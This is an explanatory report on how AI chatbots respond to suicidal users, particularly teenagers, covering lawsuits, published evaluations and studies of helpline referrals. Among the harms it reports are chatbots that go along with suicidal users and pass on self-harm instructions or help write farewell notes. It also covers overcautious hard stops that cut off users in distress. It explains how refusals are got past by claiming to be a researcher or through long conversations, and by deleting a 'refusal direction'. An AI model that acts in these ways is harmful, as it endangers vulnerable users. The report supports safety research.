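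No court has decided whether ChatGPT contributed to his death. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits against OpenAI (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). The Raines' suit is one of them (court order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). By 1 December the group had grown to 33 suits, and the two sides were arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). OpenAI calls it a service, a classification that would protect the company from the stricter rules on defective products. Eight state attorneys general have also sued OpenAI, separately from the families (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

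### Safeguards weaken in long conversations

In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones. As an example, it described a chatbot that correctly names a crisis line when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later gives an answer that breaks the company's rules. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI promised stronger safeguards for longer conversations.

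Saltz and Leibowicz write that Anthropic has described the same difficulty. They explain that a filter can catch a dangerous phrase in one message, but a user who keeps talking can gradually get the model to stop following its rules. They cite the writer Django Ellenhorn, who has described getting past a chatbot's refusals while suicidal by telling it he was a student doing research.

One likely cause is the drop in detection that Kalinich and colleagues measured. Another is that the model's own earlier replies become a large part of the text it works from. The Raines allege that Adam and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day. After weeks of replying as an agreeable confidant, a chatbot will tend to continue in that manner.

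A chatbot can keep giving helpline referrals after its other safeguards have failed, because two lines about a crisis service fit at the end of almost any message. Someone who checks a long conversation only for referrals may therefore find many of them and miss the other failures.

### How a referral goes wrong

Some chatbots give a helpline number and refuse to continue, which researchers call a hard stop. This withholds dangerous information, but it also ends what may be the only conversation the child is having about suicide.

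A chatbot can also keep talking but ignore what the child wrote. If a boy says he can't face school since a video of him went round, and the chatbot gives a reply that would suit any suicidal user, he can't tell whether it took in the part about the video.

Repeating the number gives a child who has already refused to call no new reason to do so, and the child may learn to skip the message. Some users would also rather talk to the AI than be passed to a human. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* lists this among the problems the companies have yet to solve.

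The number may also be for the wrong country. 988 covers the US and Canada, so it is useless to a child in Lebanon. According to its *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025), Inflection AI, which makes the chatbot Pi, uses an outside service, ThroughLine, to find local crisis lines. A chatbot without such a service should ask which country the child is in.

The most dangerous failure is giving a correct helpline number alongside harmful content. The Raines describe this pattern in ChatGPT's replies to Adam, and one of Grok's replies in MIRROR-Eval did the same. The number doesn't make the rest of the message less harmful, and it may even make the message look as though someone had checked it for safety.

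### Backing away as the risk grows

Clinicians who kept talking to one chatbot saw it become less inviting. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) recruited 43 US mental health professionals, including three trainees, to talk to OLMo-2-32b, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI that is roughly comparable to the small commercial model GPT-4o mini.

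The participants played five fictional clients. Each client revealed seven risk factors, one per message: a past suicide attempt, past suicidal thoughts, past self-injury, a psychiatric hospital stay, a diagnosis of depression, hopelessness and a stressful event. The order differed between clients, and participants put each statement into their own words. After every reply, the participant marked whether the model had

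- named the risk;
- shown empathy;
- encouraged the client to seek support;
- given a specific resource, such as a crisis line;
- invited the client to keep talking about the problem.

Across 829 replies, the model almost always showed empathy and encouraged the client to seek support. It gave a specific resource in 41% of replies and invited more conversation in only 14%.

Invitations to keep talking also became rarer. For a message about past self-injury, the estimated chance of one fell from about 5% at the start of a conversation to 0.8% by the seventh message. Over the same seven messages, the model became more likely to name the risk, and this combination is the opposite of what a clinician would do.

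Judd and colleagues interpret this as withdrawal in response to risk. But every message added one risk factor, so the conversation's length and the risk increased together, and it is unclear which caused the change. A comparison with seven messages about a holiday or a house move would help. The study also tested only one model, from early 2025. Adult professionals wrote the messages, and only one person rated each reply.

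The problem may be wider. Saltz and Leibowicz describe an earlier study that applied the same five criteria to six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and found that few consistently kept the conversation open. That study used single messages, so it can't confirm the decline.

A chatbot can thus fail in two ways during a long conversation. It can keep engaging with the user but give in to him, as ChatGPT did with Adam if the Raines are right, or it can stay polite but stop asking questions, as OLMo did.

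### Does it help to tell the model that a message is suicidal?

One possible remedy is to have a classifier alert the chatbot when a user is suicidal, so that it treats the message as serious. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested this against giving the chatbot instructions written with clinicians.

The researchers used three sets of real social media posts: 1,504 from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, 1,500 from a collection made for detecting self-harm, and 243 from X that annotators had marked as being about self-harm. Eight models replied to each post under four conditions: the post alone, with a label, with the clinicians' protocol, and with both. This design separates the effect of telling a model what a post is about from the effect of telling it how to answer.

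For the Reddit posts, the label listed themes that a classifier had found, such as loneliness or feeling like a burden. For the other two sets, it marked the post as concerning self-harm. The protocol had three levels of concern. At the highest, the model should put immediate safety first, give crisis resources and connect the person with someone they trust. At the middle level, it should validate the person's feelings, ask directly about safety and encourage them to seek support. At the lowest, it should respond with empathy and not escalate needlessly.

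A language model then checked whether each reply refused to engage with the child. Giving only a referral counted as a refusal. The model also checked for 29 problems, grouped as inattention, stigma, inaccurate information, uncritical agreement and overconfidence. A reply counted as risky if it had at least one of the 29 problems.

#### Labels and instructions

With no additions, outright avoidance was mostly limited to two small models. Phi-4-mini refused to engage with 21% to 28% of posts, depending on the dataset, and Llama-3.1-8B with 10% to 19%. Most of the others almost never refused. But risky replies were common in every model, at 18% to 64% on the Reddit posts, mainly because of inattention.

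The label made four of the eight models riskier on the Reddit posts, and made none of them significantly safer.

| Model | Risky replies without label | Risky replies with label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.4% | 56.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 49.3% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.5% | 71.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 51.7% | 64.4% |

Llama's refusals fell from 12.9% to 1.2% at the same time, so a test that measured only refusals would have shown a large improvement. But labelling the posts as being about self-harm seems to have replaced one kind of problem with another. On the posts from X, the label cut Gemma's inattentive replies from 11.9% to 6.2% but raised those with inaccurate information from 13.6% to 63.2%. The inaccuracies included referrals to irrelevant or untrustworthy support services and advice to escalate when the post didn't call for it.

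The protocol worked far better. On its own, it significantly reduced risk in 22 of 24 comparisons (eight models on three datasets). With the label added, it did so in all 24, though 1.9% to 3.3% of replies to the Reddit posts were still risky. Inaccurate information in replies to these posts also fell sharply, for example from 10.5% to 0.6% in Gemini 3.8 Flash.

These results seem to conflict with SAFE-Teen, where extra instructions did not improve how models handled indirect suicide risk, but the tasks were different. Many people on the Reddit forum say openly that they are suicidal, so the models mainly had to choose a good reply, whereas the simulated teenagers in SAFE-Teen only hinted at suicidal thoughts. The protocol was also much more specific about what to do than the extra instructions in SAFE-Teen.

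The size of the improvement is less certain than its direction. Goel and colleagues developed the protocol with clinicians on their own team and scored the replies with an adapted version of their own checklist, so the protocol and the checklist are probably based on the same idea of a good reply. The models answered single posts, not conversations, and nobody asked the people who wrote the posts whether the replies would have helped. Those people's ages were also unknown.

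#### The refusal direction

Goel and colleagues studied the models' internal workings to learn why a model would refuse to talk to someone who is only asking for support.

A language model turns the text it processes into long lists of numbers called activations. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers gave the models ordinary harmful requests and harmless ones, leaving out anything about suicide or self-harm, and averaged the activations for each group. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives a direction in this space. Researchers call it the refusal direction because earlier research found that shifting a model's activations along such a direction makes the model refuse, and that removing the direction makes it comply.

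This direction also predicted which suicidal posts the models refused. In a random pair of one refused and one answered post, the refused post lay further along the direction 88% to 93% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B and 73% to 90% of the time in Phi-4-mini. A disclosure of suicidal thoughts can therefore trigger the same mechanism as a request for help with a crime, although this doesn't prove that the model mistakes one for the other.

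The researchers then deleted the direction from these two models' activations at every layer. The table gives the results for a sample of Reddit posts chosen to include many that the models had refused.

| | Phi-4-mini before | Phi-4-mini after | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused to engage | 35.3% | 18.6% | 34.0% | 0.3% |
| Named the risk of suicide or self-harm | 49.8% | 38.4% | 73.7% | 52.6% |
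| Risky reply | 44.7% | 71.4% | 48.2% | 71.9% |

Deleting the direction made the models say more, but their replies got worse. The deletion removes an obstacle to answering without teaching the model what to say. It also made the models less likely to mention suicide or self-harm, perhaps because the direction partly encodes how serious a subject is. And it reduced refusals that a child may need. Phi-4-mini's refusals of ordinary harmful requests fell from 95% to 12%, and Llama's from 87% to 2%.

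The protocol also moved activations away from refusal, so the researchers tested whether this explained its benefit. When they put the missing refusal component back into Phi-4-mini while it was following the protocol, refusals of Reddit posts rose from 1.7% to 10.5%, but only 3.7% of replies were risky. Most of the benefit in that model must have come from something else the protocol changed. Llama's results were less clear, because random changes to its activations reduced refusals about as much.

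A company that trains a chatbot to stop refusing conversations about suicidal thoughts also has to train or instruct it in what a good reply contains, and make sure it still refuses dangerous requests.

### What the companies' chatbots do

Companies differ mainly in how much a chatbot does besides naming a crisis line. Saltz and Leibowicz compared their published policies in February 2026.

| Company | Published approach to suicide and self-harm |
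|---|---|
| Google (Gemini) | Redirects a high-risk message to crisis resources without continuing the conversation |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Responds with empathy, offers calming exercises and directs the user to crisis lines and professional care |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Shows a crisis banner when a classifier detects risk; tests whether Claude agrees with hopeless thoughts |
| Meta (Llama) | Supplies a filter that other developers can use to block messages or show a banner, if they choose |
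| xAI (Grok) | Shares crisis resources, reportedly inconsistently |
| DeepSeek | No published policy on self-harm |

A chatbot may not follow its written policy. Liao and colleagues recorded harmful conversations with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which probably wouldn't have happened if the model reliably stopped at the first sign of danger. However, Google's app may have added filters that the test didn't include.

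OpenAI has made the clearest change since February, using safety summaries and training on context to move ChatGPT away from treating each message separately. In June, Partnership on AI sorted the industry's responses into six common types, from crisis line referrals to therapeutic techniques such as grounding, which directs a distressed person's attention to what they can see, hear and touch. Most prominent companies now use several of these, but they have not agreed on when to use each one or how to tell whether any of them works.

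### The case for a fixed reply

A chatbot can fail badly when it writes freely, so a company might prefer to show one approved message every time. Clinicians could check each word, translators could prepare it for every country, and engineers could test whether it appears when it should. They couldn't be as certain about a language model's answers. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) explains that a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, and that companies keep updating their models in ways that change the answers.

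The number of people at risk strengthens the case for a fixed message. An estimated 1.2 million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent when talking to ChatGPT. If it handled 99.9% of them safely, 1,200 people a week would still get a reply that could do harm, such as an offer to write a farewell letter. A fixed message can be cold or useless, but it won't make an offer like that.

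Some people who work on youth suicide want more of this rigidity. The Jed Foundation's *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry* calls for hard-coded suicide protocols that interrupt and redirect the user every time. In April 2026, California legislators considered a bill on "crisis interruption pauses" for companion chatbots (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 1988*, 2026). The Raines also fault OpenAI for letting the conversations continue, pointing out that ChatGPT refused when users asked for the full text of a copyrighted book.

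But a fixed reply appears only if something detects the danger. The Raines allege that the last image Adam sent, hours before he died, scored 0% for self-harm risk. Detection also produces false alarms. In the imaginary service described earlier, seven out of eight flagged users were not at risk, and a hard stop would cut all of them off. Companies would be tempted to stop any conversation that contains the word "suicide". In FOX 10 Phoenix's *Study warns AI chatbots may mishandle suicide-related questions*, Ateev Mehrotra of Brown University, who co-wrote a study of chatbots' answers to such questions, attributes that temptation to "risk-aversion lawyers and so forth" and rejects the approach.

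The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a chatbot can stop providing harmful content without ending the conversation. The Jed Foundation's letter also asks for coping support and help in reaching trusted adults, which a helpline number alone doesn't provide. The chatbot the Raines describe should have refused many of Adam's requests outright, but it could have done so and still kept asking him who else knew about his suicidal thoughts.

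A company can script the parts of a reply where variation is dangerous. The crisis line for the child's country and the instruction to contact emergency services should be the same every time, and a check outside the model should block information about suicide methods however long the conversation has lasted. The model can write the rest, following a protocol like the one Goel and colleagues tested. No study has yet compared this mixture with a fully scripted reply, so the case for it rests on the known failures of replies that are entirely scripted or entirely written by the model.

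The limits of repeating a helpline number are easiest to see when a child rejects it. Suppose a chatbot has given a 16-year-old boy 988 twice, and he writes, "stop telling me to call that im not doing it". A rote reply would give the number a third time. A better one might be, "Okay, I hear you. What is it about calling that puts you off?" If he hates talking on the phone, the chatbot can tell him that he can text instead. If he fears what will happen afterwards, it can explain what it knows about the service, without promising that nobody will find out. It can also return to something he wrote earlier: "You said your cousin is the one person who gets it. Is she awake?"

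If he then writes that he is going to act tonight, the chatbot should give the emergency number again, even though he has asked it to stop, because doing so now responds directly to what he has just said.

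## How well do today's chatbots respond when tested?

In 2016, well before ChatGPT existed, Adam Miner and colleagues reported in *JAMA Internal Medicine* how four phone assistants responded when users said they wanted to kill themselves. Siri and Google Now named a suicide helpline, but Samsung's S Voice and Microsoft's Cortana did not. None gave a helpline to users who said they were depressed. Chatbots are much harder to test because they write a new reply each time and can keep going for hours, whereas those assistants mostly picked prepared answers to single statements.

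### The 2025 tests

Few tests have focused on teenagers. In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, one researcher posed as a teenager and sent 25 popular chatbots prepared messages about three situations: suicidal thoughts, a sexual assault and substance use. Two paediatricians scored the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had written the replies.

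General assistants named a specific source of help in 22 of their 30 conversations (73.3%), and companion apps in 5 of their 45 (11.1%). The companion apps recognised that the teenager needed outside help in 18 conversations, but in at least 13 of those they named no specific source. Only a third of all the conversations concerned suicidal thoughts, so 73.3% is not a rate for suicidal teenagers, though scores were similar in the three situations. Each chatbot had only one attempt at each situation.

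Apps made for mental health also performed poorly. Pichowicz and colleagues (2025) sent 29 of them a series of messages that expressed increasing suicidal risk. According to *What AI Chatbots Get Wrong in a Crisis* (Moen, 2026), none met the full standard for a crisis response, and about half met a looser one.

McBain and colleagues (2025) tested which questions about suicide chatbots will answer by sending ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions at five levels of risk, 100 times each, for a total of 9,000 replies. Each question was sent on its own, with no simulated user or follow-up messages. HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* reports that none of the three gave a direct answer to the riskiest questions, while ChatGPT and Claude always answered the safest ones. At the levels in between, the chatbots did not meaningfully distinguish more dangerous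 questions from less dangerous ones. Compared with ChatGPT, the odds of a direct answer were twice as high for Claude and less than a tenth as high for Gemini. Gemini's caution is not necessarily safer, since a chatbot can also refuse questions that a worried friend needs answered.

In 2025, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, looked for failures in ChatGPT by posing as 13-year-olds. They also sent 60 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs through OpenAI's programming interface, 20 times each, and judged 53% of the 1,200 replies harmful. Many of the prompts asked for dangerous material, so the figure measures how often ChatGPT complied with such requests, not how often a teenager who says she feels hopeless gets a harmful reply.

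*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 2,044 messages from 12 public collections, which include counselling transcripts, forum posts and synthetic conversations. Of these messages, 380 expressed suicidal ideation and 139 described non-suicidal self-injury. Each model replied to each message three times, without any earlier conversation. GPT-4o mini then scored every reply from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate).

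| Model | Harmful replies to suicidal ideation | Harmful replies to self-injury |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0.35% | 1.20% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.96% | 1.92% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.14% | 2.88% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.19% | 4.80% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 6.40% | 17.51% |

Every model did worse on self-injury. Many of Grok's harmful replies began with a caution or a suggestion to contact a professional, but then gave instructions. GPT-4o mini was rarely harmful, but about 27% of its replies to suicidal ideation got a middling score, often because it apologised, said it couldn't help and recommended a professional.

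GPT-4o mini scored its own replies as well as those of the other four chatbots, though its own received the lowest average. Its scores barely changed when it scored the same reply again, which shows that they were consistent but not that a clinician would have agreed with them.

### What the companies report

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. An automated system scored the conversations. Clinicians who compared a smaller set of answers found that the updated model gave 52% fewer undesirable ones than GPT-4o, an older model.

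Anthropic's figures from December 2025 are more revealing because the company tested the same models in three ways. In the first test, Claude received one message that clearly expressed risk. In the second, it held a longer simulated conversation. In the third, it picked up partway through real conversations that users had shared with Anthropic.

| Appropriate responses | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
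|---|---|---|
| One message with a clear risk | 97.2% | 98.6% |
| A longer simulated conversation | 56% | 86% |
| Continuing a real conversation | 36% | 70% |

A test of single messages would have found almost no difference between the two models. The third test is especially hard because earlier versions of Claude wrote part of the conversation, sometimes badly, and the new model had to correct the earlier mistakes. A child's conversation with a chatbot may be in a similar state after an hour of poor replies.

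Both companies have since replaced these models. Each company wrote its own tests, decided what counted as a good response and chose what to publish, so the figures are better for comparing models from the same company than for comparing the two companies.

### Recognising a crisis but giving incomplete help

Chatbots are good at spotting distress but often fail to refer users to help, according to the main finding of *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a study published in October 2026 by the AI company Scale AI. TIME reported the finding on 9 October in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026). The study tested 25 models on 718 conversations. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side, which has one message in 299 conversations and three in nearly all the others. The user is under 18 in 209 of the 718 conversations.

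Each conversation has its own checklist of 6 to 20 items, and clinicians gave each item a weight from 1 to 20. Three language models judge whether the chatbot's final reply satisfies each item, and the majority decides. The score is the weight of the satisfied items divided by the total weight. For example, if a checklist's total weight were 36 and the reply satisfied only two items, worth 18 and 6, it would score 67%.

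The best model, Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4% and the median model 71.4%. Llama 4 Maverick came last with 41.2%, mainly because it often didn't detect that the user was in crisis. Scores also varied a lot between the criteria for a good reply.

| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid shaming or lecturing | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful suggestions | 94.5% | 97.0% |
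| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Give suitable crisis resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Offer steps that reduce the distress | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Say that it isn't a clinician | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The models avoided harm well but were much worse at giving practical help. When a model met every item on recognising the crisis, it still missed at least one item on resources 35.3% of the time.

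Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the incomplete responses and found that 94.5% still offered some way to reach a human, and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. The 5.5% that offered no such route at any point amount to about 2% of all the conversations in which the model recognised the crisis. The more common problem was incomplete or generic guidance, such as a crisis number without the specific safety step the situation called for.

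Across all models, scores were about the same whether the user was planning to harm themselves (70.0%) or already acting on the plan (71.9%). Scores were also nearly equal for children (70.7%) and adults (71.0%). But the children's checklists didn't require the resources that minors in particular need, so the children's score doesn't show that the replies suited them.

Most of the missing steps were within the models' ability. For items that a model had failed, the researchers showed it its own reply and one that satisfied the item, without saying which was which. They asked which was the better message to send. They also showed it the item and asked which reply satisfied it. For 85% of the weight that models had lost, the model identified the reply that satisfied the item but didn't consider it the better message. This doesn't explain why the models left the steps out, but it suggests that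 clear instructions could help, as they did when Goel and colleagues gave models a clinicians' protocol.

### VERA-MH: letting the conversation develop

DistressBench sends the same next user message whatever the chatbot writes. In *VERA-MH*, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) instead had a language model play the user and react to each reply. Most of the team work for Spring Health, a mental health company. They created 100 simulated users: 30 at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at no risk. Each has two conversations of up to 30 turns with the chatbot.

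A second language model judges whether the chatbot detects possible risk, asks about it, guides the user to human care, is supportive, and is honest about the limits of an AI. It works through up to 35 questions, most of them answered yes or no, starting with the most serious failures in each area. The first failure it finds in an area sets that area's rating to either "high potential for harm" or "suboptimal". A chatbot gets "best practice" only if the judge finds no failure.

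Suppose a user writes that her family won't have to worry about her soon, and the chatbot replies warmly but never asks what she means. VERA-MH would rate the failure to ask as potentially very harmful, despite the warm reply. The company that makes the chatbot could also see which question the chatbot failed.

Belli and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4, and rated each area separately instead of giving one overall score. This keeps the detail but makes the models harder to rank. Rein and colleagues cite a related study by several of the same researchers that also found models better at recognising a crisis than at acting on it.

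In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) checked whether the automated judge agrees with clinicians. Six clinicians took part, with three rating each of 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 or Gemini 3. Their agreement with one another, corrected for chance, was 0.77 out of 1, and the judge's agreement with their consensus was 0.81. The higher figure doesn't mean the judge is better than a clinician, because a consensus is steadier than one person's opinion. Clinicians elsewhere might agree less, since these six all worked for Spring Health and had trained on the same scoring guide. The study also used an earlier version of VERA-MH with only ten simulated users.

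### ChatGPT before and after its teenage version

The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, a comparison that few other tests offer. It ran the first tests in July and early August, then repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts after the launch, sending more than 4,000 prompts in all. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes testers discussing self-harm or an eating disorder for up to an hour, including one who posed as a 13-year-old girl.

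After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than a quarter of the crisis referrals the institute thought it should have given. It also fell below the institute's 95% pass mark on three of five severe harms. ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual role-play, but some other protections had weakened since the earlier round. Testers who had registered as adults never got the teenage version, even after they told ChatGPT they were 13 and it acknowledged their age.

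OpenAI disputes the results, saying the testing did not reflect how its safeguards for teenagers work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026). That objection may have some merit for features that depend on an account's history. It is less convincing when a chatbot fails to give a referral, since a child in crisis needs one however new the account is. The institute gets part of its funding from the technology industry, including some companies whose products it tests, but says it has full editorial independence.

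### What has improved?

The clearest evidence of improvement comes from Transluce, a research organisation that tested old and new models with the same simulated users. In August 2026 it published results from more than 50,000 conversations with 77 model versions released between May 2024 and July 2026 by companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek. A language model played 157 users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, in conversations averaging about 20 messages. Automated judges scored 14 kinds of behaviour that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

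The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they connected users with human support much more often than older ones did. They also reinforced delusions and mania less often, in about 2% to 36% of the conversations depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. A teenager who plainly tells a leading general assistant that she wants to die is therefore likely to get a better reply in late 2026 than two years earlier.

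The remaining failures often occur when the user asks for help with a task. Transluce found that recent models will still write fiction when the details suggest that the story is about the user's own death. A few also helped users write farewell notes. A chatbot could make the same mistake with the boy who wants help with a letter to his little brother "for later".

Models also still have trouble with hints. In a test by the company Mpathic, reported by Axios, clinicians designed 300 role-plays of 10 to 15 turns for six leading models. The models mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when the risk was subtle or emerged gradually. Trained clinicians scored the replies, according to GeekWire, so a lenient automated judge can't explain the result. SAFE-Teen found the same weakness with simulated teenagers. In MIRROR-Eval, companion apps gave far fewer crisis referrals than general assistants.

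Transluce, with help from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also compared the finished apps with models reached through a programming interface. It found that the apps were not generally safer, apart from showing banners with crisis resources. This makes it less likely that the failures in SAFE-Teen and similar tests would disappear if researchers used the apps.

### Why do the scores disagree?

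A model can look nearly perfect in one test and poor in another, partly because the tests measure different things. For example, the poor reply to the girl with the biology quiz gave her the 988 number and went straight back to the biology. Brewster and colleagues' measure of referrals would count that reply as a success. It would probably get a middling score from Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues because it contains nothing dangerous. VERA-MH would give it the worst rating because it didn't ask what she meant.

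Tests also differ in which replies they count. Rein and colleagues scored only the last reply, reasoning that this is what the user is left with. Giving credit for a step taken at any point would have added 13.5% to the items marked as satisfied. SAFE-Teen counts each chatbot's worst attempt, so its failure rates are bound to be higher.

Checklists can favour long replies, which have more chances to satisfy an item. The top-scoring model in DistressBench wrote a median of 747 words per reply, compared with 320 for the typical model, and fell to seventh place after an adjustment for length. The adjustment may be too harsh, because it takes words to name a crisis line and make a plan. But 747 words is still far too long for a child who may act within minutes.

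Experts disagree on whether a chatbot should encourage the child to keep talking. Judd and colleagues counted an invitation to continue as a good sign, while the Youth AI Safety Institute criticised ChatGPT for inviting users to stay in the chat, even during a crisis. A chatbot can meet both standards by asking about the suicidal thoughts and continuing to steer the child towards a person. A scorer who checks only whether a reply ends with an invitation can't distinguish this approach from an attempt to hold the child's attention.

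Clinicians disagree even when they use the same scoring guide. In DistressBench, pairs of clinicians agreed on about 75% of the items about recognising distress, because some wanted the chatbot to name the danger and others were satisfied if it acted on it. Rein and colleagues also asked the clinicians to rate the safety of each turn in a conversation, but discarded the ratings because agreement was barely better than chance. Nobody yet has a reliable way to identify the exact point where a conversation goes wrong.

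The choice of automated judge affects chatbots' scores more than their rankings. When Rein and colleagues replaced all three judges, the average score fell by 4.5 percentage points but the order of the models hardly changed. A difference of a few points between separate tests therefore means little, but a large difference between models in the same test is worth taking seriously.

Whether a refusal counts as a success or a failure also depends on the test. One model in DistressBench returned nothing in 7.5% of conversations, probably because of a safety filter. This happened in 34.2% of the conversations in which a user's agitation was escalating, but in only 0.8% of those about suicide planning. A test that checks only for harmful text would count these empty replies as safe, whereas DistressBench scored them zero.

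### What can't a simulated user show?

Researchers simulate suicidal users because they can't ethically give a child in crisis a chatbot that might fail. Simulation also lets them repeat a conversation with different models. But these tests don't measure how often chatbots fail real children. Transluce designed many of its simulated users as difficult cases, and nearly a third of VERA-MH's simulated users are at high risk of suicide, a far higher share than among people who use a chatbot for homework.

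A language model may also imitate someone in distress poorly. The first simulated users in VERA-MH wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. Belli and colleagues then instructed them to write more naturally and to leave if the chatbot seemed to have nothing more to offer, and many ended the conversation in apparent frustration. Clinicians in Bentley and colleagues' study still gave the conversations mixed ratings for realism. It isn't clear what the clinicians should have compared them with, since people write to chatbots more bluntly than they talk to therapists.

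Transluce made its simulations more realistic by using anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude. Anthropic also had Claude continue real conversations, which is even closer to actual use. However, these include only conversations that users chose to share, and the users never answer Claude's new replies.

Tests with simulated users cannot show how a chatbot's reply affects a real child. A simulated girl may write that she feels better because her instructions or the tone of the conversation make that a plausible next line. If she agrees to wake her mother, researchers cannot check whether she did or how she is the next morning, because she does not exist. Researchers would have to follow real children after the conversation ends to learn whether a chatbot's reply makes them safer.

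## Do children who are pointed to a helpline use it, and does it help them?

OpenAI says that ChatGPT pointed Adam Raine to help more than 100 times. A referral can protect a child only if the child contacts the helpline and talking to a counsellor helps. Researchers know very little about whether children who are referred make contact. They know something about whether the conversation helps, because crisis lines can study the people who contact them.

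### Do young people make contact?

In their August 2026 review, Zuromski and colleagues found no study of whether young people use the crisis resources that chatbots name. Chatbot companies could answer part of the question, because their apps can count how many users tap on a crisis line, but they don't share these figures. All four reviewers work at Crisis Text Line, and one idea they want researchers to test is having chatbots connect children directly to counsellors, which could bring the service more users. However, others can check whether any study of young people's use of these resources has been published without relying on the reviewers' judgement.

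Some referrals fail before the child decides whether to use them. Pichowicz and colleagues tested 29 apps and found that most gave emergency contacts, but many could not give accurate information about them.

The review also cites *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), which draws on written accounts from 53 US adults who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis, and on interviews with 16 clinicians and mental health advocates. None of the 53 adults reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot had repeatedly recommended one. According to the review, some found the referral distressing. One respondent was frustrated that the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and went to sleep without calling.

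This survey is weak evidence about suicidal children. No respondent was under 18, and only four described active suicidal thoughts. Ajmani and colleagues don't report how many received a referral, so the share who ignored one is unknown. Even if all 53 received one, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. The survey also recruited only people who had used AI in a crisis, so it missed anyone who had called a helpline instead.

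Many respondents got help in other ways. After the conversation, 22% tried a coping technique the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend or relative. A study that counted only calls to helplines would miss this help. Telling an aunt may help a child more than texting a helpline counsellor, because the aunt can come over.

Automatic referrals on other platforms seem to have had little success. Ajmani and colleagues cite an analysis of search engine records as evidence that helpline notices do little to increase helpline use. Many social media platforms also show a hotline automatically when a user searches for or posts words such as "suicide". *Improving uptake of mental health crisis resources* (Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, 2023) studied whether young people use these hotlines. Ajmani and colleagues cite it as showing that few people do when platforms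 display them without regard to context.

### Answering the reasons for not calling

A chatbot can also ask what discourages the user from calling a helpline and respond to the answer. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*, tested a simple version of this on Koko, an app whose users post about stressful situations and help one another see them differently. In August and September 2017, Koko's classifier and human moderators flagged posts by 1,580 users as a possible crisis (suicidal thoughts, self-injury or abuse).

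Koko showed all of these users a list of crisis services suited to their country and problem. About half, chosen at random, saw nothing more. Koko asked the others how likely they were to use the services, and only 21.8% answered "very likely". Those who gave any other answer could choose from a menu of common reasons for not calling and read a short response to each. More than half chose "I just want to chat", and 42.5% didn't want anyone to call the police. Some also said that their thoughts were too intense to share (30.7%), that they didn't trust professionals (19.7%) or that they had no phone (13.7%).

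Only 41.3% of users later reported whether they had tried any of the services, typically after about 11 hours. Among them, 48.9% of the group that got the extra questions said they had, compared with 39.8% of the other group. At those rates, Koko would have to ask 11 people the extra questions for one more person to try a service. If none of the users who didn't reply had tried one, the rates would be 20.5% and 16.1%, and Koko would have to ask 23 people.

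Koko didn't record users' ages, so the trial can't show whether children responded differently from adults. It probably included many children, since users in a separate survey averaged 18 years old.

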